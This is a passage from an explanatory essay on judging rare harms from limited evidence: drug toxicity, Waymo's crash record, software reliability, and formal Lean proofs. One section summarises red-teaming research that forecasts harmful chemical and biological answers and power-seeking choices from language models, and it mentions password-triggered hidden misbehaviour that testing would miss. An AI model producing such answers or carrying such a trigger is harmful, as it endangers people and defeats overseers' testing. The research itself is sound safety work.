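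This accounts for the delay, because a liver cell has many copies of mitochondrial DNA and its existing proteins keep working for a while, so it can lose a good deal of that DNA before it runs short of energy. It then falls back on a process that produces lactic acid, and fat that it would normally burn builds up inside it. Doctors found both in the patients. Stopping the drug doesn't remove the fialuridine already in the DNA, which would explain why people got worse after their last dose.

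It also explains much of the misleading animal evidence. Fialuridine has to cross the mitochondrial membrane to reach mitochondrial DNA, and in human cells a protein called hENT1 carries it across. Mouse mitochondria lack this transporter. Jolly and colleagues treat this as established, while Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014), in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, say only that some evidence supports it. A rat experiment that Lilly ran after the deaths fits the explanation. The Institute of Medicine reports that the rats received over 1,000 times the human dose for ten weeks, and that nearly all the fialuridine in their liver DNA was in the cell nucleus, not the mitochondria. All the rats survived, but they had enlarged mitochondria and raised lactic acid.

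Not every animal is protected from fialuridine's toxicity. Woodchucks carry a virus similar to hepatitis B, and researchers at Cornell University had been testing the drug on them since December 1992. After 28 days, some of the treated animals had fat in their livers, but so did one on placebo, so the researchers could draw no conclusion. In 1994 they repeated the experiment for 12 weeks at a dose comparable to those in the human studies. Between 78 and 111 days after the first dose, every treated woodchuck died or became so ill that the researchers had to put it down. Animals without the virus suffered as badly as those with it.

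| Species | Two to four weeks of treatment | More than two months of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mice and rats | No liver failure | No liver failure, even at many times the human dose |
| Woodchucks | Some fat in the liver, also in one animal on placebo | No treated animal survived |
| People | Mild side effects during treatment; one clear death four months later | Liver failure in 7 of 10 |

### What would have caught it

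A test had to use a vulnerable species and last long enough to reveal the harm. The six-month mouse study was long enough but used the wrong species, and the first woodchuck study ended too soon.

A longer human trial would certainly have revealed the harm, since that is how doctors discovered it. But staggering when patients started might have spared some of them. Ten patients started within about a month of each other, so by the time the first became seriously ill, the others had taken the drug for two months or more. Suppose three patients had started three months before everyone else. If the true rate of liver failure was 7 in 10, the chance that at least one of the three would have developed it is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The investigators could then have stopped before treating the rest. The Institute of Medicine recommended that investigators planning long trials consider whether they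 have enough evidence of safety to enrol many patients at once.

Xu and colleagues tested a way to detect the harm before any patient takes the drug. They destroyed liver cells in mice and replaced them with human liver cells, which grew into a working liver. At a very high dose of fialuridine, all 15 of these mice were lethargic by the third day and one died, so the researchers stopped on the fourth. Ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for two weeks. Only the human parts of the liver were damaged. At a dose only ten times the highest in the 1993 trial, the mice with human liver cells showed slight signs of liver injury within 14 days. Sofosbuvir, a related drug that does not harm patients' livers, did not harm these mice either.

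The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which drug was dangerous, and two drugs are too few to show how often such a test would miss a harm or raise a false alarm. A better test is clearly desirable. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* (Atienzar, Blomme and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of 150 drugs that had harmed people. Animal studies had predicted 71% of the harms, and liver damage was among the hardest to predict.

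### Did anyone need the mechanism to choose the test?

Jolly and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to look for a liver cell that could reproduce the harm in a dish. They first checked that their candidates contained the transporter hENT1 and the enzymes that activate fialuridine. Because they expected damage to build up slowly, they chose cells that survive for weeks without dividing. These cells showed damage to their mitochondria after two weeks. A more common type of liver cell also had the transporter, but it divides too fast for long experiments, and three days of treatment did not reproduce the harm. A researcher who did not know the mechanism could easily have run the three-day test and declared the drug safe.

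Knowledge of this kind also helps researchers decide how long to watch patients. The Institute of Medicine recommended at least six months of follow-up for drugs suspected of altering DNA, and researchers can apply that advice only if they know roughly what a drug does.

The woodchuck experiment, on the other hand, needed none of this. The Cornell researchers chose woodchucks because they carry a similar virus, and the animals were already taking the drug before the trial began. If the first study had lasted 12 weeks, it would probably have revealed the danger before anyone considered mitochondria. The experiment on mice with human livers relied on an equally general idea, that human tissue may react differently from mouse tissue. Xu and colleagues looked for damage with routine measurements of enzymes and lactic acid. A rule to test every drug on human tissue, for as long as patients will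 take it, could have revealed fialuridine's danger without any theory of how it causes harm.

The second argument seems stronger for detecting this particular harm, though it is much easier to see in hindsight which general rule would have worked. In early 1993 the investigators had a six-month mouse study that showed no sign of liver failure, and they had no obvious reason to distrust it. They did not need to know the mechanism to find the harm, but if they had known about the transporter, they would have realized that the mouse result was weak evidence of safety in people.

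### Diethylstilbestrol: harm to people outside the trial

Fialuridine harmed the people who took it, whereas diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, harmed the children of women who took it while pregnant. Doctors began prescribing DES in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. A placebo-controlled trial in Chicago, published in 1953, gave it to roughly half of about 1,600 women and found that it didn't work, but doctors continued to prescribe it.

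In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with cancer of the vagina. The mothers of seven had taken DES during pregnancy. The doctors compared each patient with four women of similar age who did not have the cancer, and none of those 32 women's mothers had taken it. Later that year the FDA warned doctors not to prescribe DES to pregnant women.

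These cancers appeared in the daughters, so following the mothers for longer would not have revealed them. Following the daughters might not have been enough either, because the cancer affects only about 1 in 1,000 of those exposed in the womb. The women on DES in the Chicago trial would have had around 400 daughters. Even if investigators had traced all of them for decades, there was about a two-in-three chance of finding no case.

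Doctors noticed the link without knowing how DES caused the cancer, because it was almost unknown in women so young that even a handful of cases in one hospital was strange. Knowing the mechanism might have helped in a different way, by drawing attention to the fetus, which was also receiving the drug. The early deaths with fialuridine were much harder to interpret, because people with hepatitis B and HIV often die of liver disease anyway.

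### How often harms emerge after approval

Regulators know that trials before approval are limited. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, recommends that about 1,500 people should normally have taken a drug intended for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. A harm as common as fialuridine's would be obvious in such a group. But if none of the 100 people treated for a year suffers a particular harm, its yearly rate could still be as high as 3%. Harms that take several years to develop would not appear. The guideline recommends larger or longer studies when there is a specific reason to expect late harms, as regulators do with some gene therapies.

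Many problems are discovered only once a drug is on the market. Downing and colleagues examined the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 in a 2017 study. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or named in a public safety announcement. The first such action came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

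*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. It covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on the basis of surrogate endpoints, between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025 the agency had taken some safety action on 36 of them (69%), a median of 2.2 years after approval. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 69% includes drugs that only had ordinary additions to their label's warnings, and such additions made up most of the actions. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety announcement, and two left the market for safety reasons. Together these are at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%.

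The most serious cases can take much longer. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawing a drug. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of the harm and 10 years to the first withdrawal. In 71% of all 462 cases, the best evidence was reports about individual patients who had already been harmed. Reasoning from a mechanism was the best evidence in only 12%.

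How many harms people find depends partly on how hard they look. For 13 of the 52 cancer drugs, the FDA had required the company to examine safety in its follow-up studies. Of these 13, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety data on drugs it was already worried about, but the difference could also mean that some of the other drugs have harms nobody has found yet.

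## Driverless cars: how much testing a rare failure demands

As with drugs, the most serious harms from driverless cars are too rare to show up before the product is in wide use. Software built largely on neural networks decides when the car steers and brakes. The networks contain an enormous number of values set by training, and even the engineers often cannot say why a car braked at one moment and not another. A regulator can still judge the car by its record, because miles are easy to count and police reports on crashes between human drivers provide a comparison.

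### The miles needed to judge a death rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared driverless cars against the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as an independent trial, so the rule of three applies. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate, a car would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

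That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. The same kind of calculation gives about 435 million miles if there is one death and 578 million if there are two. The result would also show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Showing an improvement takes far longer, because the test has to tell two similar rates apart. If λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the car's true rate, the number of miles needed is

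*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The test distance *n* is more than 11 billion miles if the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, and 215 billion miles if it is 5% below.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
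|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove a car's safety by test driving before releasing it. When they wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project has since become Waymo, a driverless taxi company, and has accumulated its miles mostly by carrying passengers. So the public has been using the cars while Waymo was still gathering evidence of their safety, as patients do with a newly approved drug.

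### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to the company's regularly updated *Safety Impact* page. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

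| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on those counts and treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so they reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. The reductions are still much too large to be due to chance.

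The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and better software can do little about a driver who hits a car from behind.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. The national rate implies roughly three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately. Its count of crashes causing serious injury or worse includes them, so at most three of those crashes were fatal. If all three were, the record would be no better than the national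 rate. Even with no deaths, the mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars are no worse.

If Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes, they probably also have far fewer fatal ones, since they do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted. But this inference uses serious crashes as a surrogate endpoint for deaths, and the heart drugs in CAST show how a plausible surrogate can fail. Software might avoid the crashes that usually injure people and still make an unusual mistake that kills. Waymo also cites a simulation based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those figures depend on how well the simulation represents the road and the people on it.

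### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses the comparison group, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the present level of safety, which includes both. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Better vehicles therefore explain little of the difference. Nobody has a good figure for how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo's cars can't yet be compared with those drivers alone.

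Location affects the human benchmark more than the type of car does. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, since a city average could be badly wrong for a taxi service that works mainly in the centre. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of its five areas gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow.

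People often don't report crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal road safety agency. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that the agency estimates go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The other two comparisons in the table aren't adjusted, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

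Driverless cars sometimes travel between passengers with nobody inside to injure, but this is unlikely to explain much of the reduction in injuries. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Airbags also go off whether or not the car is empty, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. In the United States in 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using crashes per mile would make a fleet that drives exactly like the average person look almost twice as dangerous. The national death rate has a similar defect as a benchmark, because it counts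 each death once however many vehicles were involved.

Waymo's staff did much of this research, but they published it in peer-reviewed journals, with data that others can download. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check, covering every company that reports driverless crashes. It compares the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. This method requires no mileage figures, but it cannot show whether the overall crash rate has fallen. Its results agree with Waymo's about which types of crash have fallen most.

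### School buses: a failure that the crash rates did not show

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times since the school year began. Some of these cases happened after Waymo had changed the software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December.

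The incidents injured nobody, so they did not affect the crash figures. Even if such failures sometimes injured a child, they would barely change a rate averaged over every mile. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 50,000 miles and ignores it every time. It still behaves correctly on 49,999 of those miles, and usually no child is in the way when it fails. The district found the problem because it had cameras on the buses and already knew that passing them was dangerous. This did not require knowing how the software worked, but someone had to think of checking that situation.

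Injury counts can also leave out important details of a crash. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), a news report, describes a Waymo car that struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The car had been travelling at about 17 miles per hour, and Waymo said it slowed to about 6 before the impact. The child reported only minor injuries. The crash counts as one pedestrian injury whether the car reacted faster than a person could have or should have slowed down earlier near a school. Federal investigators were looking into the crash.

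### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo regularly changes its software, so its 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions. Strictly speaking, the miles driven by an old version are evidence only about that version. A new version may be better on average and still fail in a situation the old one handled well.

Starting again with each version would take a long time. The same news report puts the fleet at about 3,000 cars and more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a new version would need about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles. If Waymo instead replaced a version after a month, that version would have driven about 17 million miles. Even if its rate of serious crashes per mile were three times the fleet's average so far, it would more likely than not have had none.

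Waymo defends combining the versions by noting that studies of automatic braking group systems from several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Combining them is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on safety. Waymo decides whether a particular update is safe to release through a separate process of simulations, tests and engineering review. The public crash record can confirm only later that this process works.

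Miles driven before an update still count as evidence about the updated car, but how much they count is uncertain, as it was for patients who had taken a related drug. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its miles. Its writer and colleagues start from the confidence that the design and earlier tests justify, then calculate how much safe driving adds. They have also extended the method to cover changes in the car or its use. The message acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence. Someone who knows exactly what an update changed can justify counting most of the old miles. Engineers who retrain a neural network may not know how its behaviour has changed, so they have a weaker case for counting them.

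### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

At 25 miles per hour, the US death rate is about one death in 3.7 million hours of driving. Engineers usually hold critical aircraft systems to a much stricter standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that standard would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take more than three centuries.

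Two papers from 1993 argued that no clever use of test results would remove this limit. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, used Bayesian statistics to ask what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no other evidence. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at first, and a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

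*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so 1,000 hours without a failure give an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of another billion is about one in a million. A verifier who wants more confidence than that must have had good reasons for it before the test began.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, examined a popular way to get such reasons. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system fails only if all three versions fail at once. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion hours. A test of 1,000 hours is easy to run. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the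 original claim.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme results

AI companies have a similar problem with language models, which may answer billions of requests but get tested on only a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it usually refuses may sometimes get a harmful answer. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Some refusals are much closer to failure than others, which a tester who only counts failures would miss.

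The method ranks the tested requests by elicitation probability and uses the ten highest to estimate how the maximum grows with the number of requests. It assumes that the base-10 logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the highest probability is about 1 in a million among 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 requests. The logarithm has halved from −6 to −3. If it keeps halving, it will be −1.5 among 10,000 requests and −0.75 among 100,000, so the worst of those 100,000 requests will get a harmful answer about 18% of the time. A developer could therefore anticipate a serious failure before seeing one.

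Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance so they could compare the forecasts with what happened. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the results. The researchers also gave a model many sets of background instructions and forecast how likely it would be to choose a power-seeking answer under the worst of them. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple-choice and may not reflect how a model would act in practice.

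These forecasts are useful, but a tenfold error is large when deciding whether to release a model. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than calculating the probability of any harmful answer. A forecast based on only ten results is also sensitive to which requests were sampled.

The method uses only the model's outputs and their probabilities, not the mechanism behind them. It assumes that the trend continues and that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues checked the trend over at most three orders of magnitude and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. The trend could also miss a failure with a separate cause. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain password, ordinary requests may never come close to triggering the misbehaviour,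 and their probabilities will not reveal it.

### Estimating a probability from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, has tried to use what happens inside a network to estimate the probability of rare outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make each of three very small language models produce a particular word or word fragment next. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the researchers measured them by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find such rare outputs reliably.

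One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias. If an input is drawn 1,000 times as often as before, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one. The other approach examined the activations, the numbers inside the network just before it chooses an output. The best version split each set of activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the two parts vary independently.

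Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that computes a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone who knows how the program behaves can estimate that a random input produces it about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries.

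Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, looked more closely at how these methods fail. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated a probability of zero. The method that recombined activations tended to overestimate, because its two parts were uncorrelated but not independent. Parulekar and Liu tried reaching the rare event in stages, just as nine successive 1 in 10 chances multiply to 1 in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted equally, their method was more accurate on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, recombining activations could do better, because it tended to overestimate. The new method assumes that a fitted statistical model describes the activations well even in the rare cases.

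The Alignment Research Center's larger aim is to replace such assumptions with deductions from the network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and the structure shows that they are independent, multiplying the three gives the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. Butler and Finelli rejected the same multiplication for separately written programs, but it is legitimate if someone can show from the network's structure that the conditions are independent.

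ARC has produced estimates of this kind without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied a basic type of neural network with random values in place of trained ones. Their algorithm starts with the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It also tracks correlations between pairs of units and, for greater accuracy, more complicated relationships among three or more. At the last layer this gives the average output. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

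The advantage was greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated a probability to within 30% even when that probability was a hundred times too small to detect by sampling with similar computation. But these networks had random values and did nothing useful. Training can create complicated relationships that the algorithm leaves out, and ARC has not yet found a general way to identify the ones that matter. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers, only one of which was trained.

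This second approach does use the mechanism, although people would not necessarily understand it. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network's structure might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, so an algorithm would have to read it. The approach also needs an exact description of the possible inputs and a reliable way to recognize a catastrophe. The possible inputs are easy to describe for a board game, but for a driverless car they are whatever happens on the street, and the nearest substitute is a simulator. An estimate for the simulator would cover stopped school buses only if the simulator's designers had included them.

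## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: a proof certified before it was explained

Mathematicians can describe a theorem exactly, unlike a street, so a proof can cover every case in a way that testing cannot. By 2021 computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis in more than 12 trillion cases, but mathematicians still did not accept it as proven, with good reason. One standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every case anyone has checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

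The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which number theorists call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, so they all lie on one vertical line. The positions of the zeros determine how far the primes can deviate from their average spacing, and many other results in number theory assume the hypothesis is true.

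### From release to certification

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consists of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), that is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. The files also prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

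*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's published timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. There was no paper, only a four-page announcement. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. Experts could make little of the outline in the announcement. One told Quanta Magazine, for its column *Transformation*, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

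The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he checked both versions and found no errors.

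On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. Another mathematician had been reading the manuscript for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians therefore had reason to doubt the proof they could read, but they could confirm Alpöge's unreadable proof within a day.

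### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, in which every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by basic rules of logic. A person could in theory check these steps by hand, but there are far too many of them. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, describes the field in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

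Lean treats this task as a matter of types. In ordinary programming, the number 7 has the type "whole number" and the word "seven" has the type "text", and many languages reject a program that tries to multiply one by the other. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. To prove a statement, someone has to build an object of the right type. Here is a complete theorem in one line:

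```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part between the second colon and the sign `:=` is the statement that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The part after `:=` is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if X, then Y" is a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y. The proof here is a function that takes a pair called `h` and returns its parts in the opposite order.

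To check the proof, Lean works out the type of each piece. The second part of `h` is a proof of B and the first is a proof of A, so the new pair is a proof of "B and A", as the statement requires. Without the swap, the pair would be a proof of "A and B", and Lean would reject it. The procedure is the same whatever A and B are about, and it involves no judgement about why the theorem is true or interesting.

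Lean's kernel, which is much smaller than the system around it, makes this final check. People and AI systems usually write short commands, which other programs turn into proof objects that can be enormous. If those programs make a mistake, the kernel normally rejects the resulting object. People can therefore trust the result without trusting Claude or knowing how it found the proof.

Authors can also cite theorems that others have already proved, such as those in Mathlib, which Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines. Until recently people did almost all formalization by hand, and the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Nobody can read proofs that fast, so confidence in them has to come from checks on the files.

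### Is the formal statement the intended one?

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a guide to such checks, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI. They are whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in their certification.

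Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the risk of a wrong statement. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might carelessly state this in Lean for all natural numbers. That version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

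That mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the false version and someone would eventually ask why. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no *n* would qualify, and the theorem would be trivially true because it would have no cases. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) treats wrong or empty statements as the main way AI translations fail. Its instructions to the AI forbid weakening a statement to get a proof through, and tell it to leave the proof openly incomplete instead.

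For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities could use a definition that was already in Mathlib. It states that for every complex number *s*, if

- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and
- *s* is not 1,

then the real part of *s* is ½. The second condition excludes the trivial zeros. It has *n* + 1 where a textbook might have *n*, because Lean's natural numbers start at zero and the first trivial zero is −2. The third condition excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to return something everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta an arbitrary value there.

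This definition is about as safe a specification as anyone could want. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and the prover had no part in choosing it. Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function has the expected properties, for example that it equals the usual infinite sum wherever that sum converges. The definition refers only to other mathematics, whereas a specification for a program or a machine also has to describe something physical.

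Many theorems are much harder to state. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. This is good evidence against errors that make a statement false, as in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not against errors that make it too weak, since a weaker statement is easier to prove.

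Sometimes the theorem proved in Lean is openly different from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader told only that the work came with checked Lean code could easily have thought it did. The kernel cannot reveal the gap because it has no access to the paper.

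### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof was so large that his computer ran out of memory compiling it. He declined to vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because Lean files can run programs while they compile. A file with a valid proof could also contain code that deletes the reader's files.

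Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's files without an error on the day of the release (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of others did the same and obtained identical copies of the exported proof, which makes a hardware fault or a tampered download very unlikely.

Code that compiles may still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim. One defines several of the propositions, and the other proves them by citing the remaining 175,185 files. A reader of these two files could be fooled if a term in them had an unusual definition. For example, if the download had included an altered copy of Mathlib in which the zeta function always equals 1, the function would have no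 zeros and the "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true.

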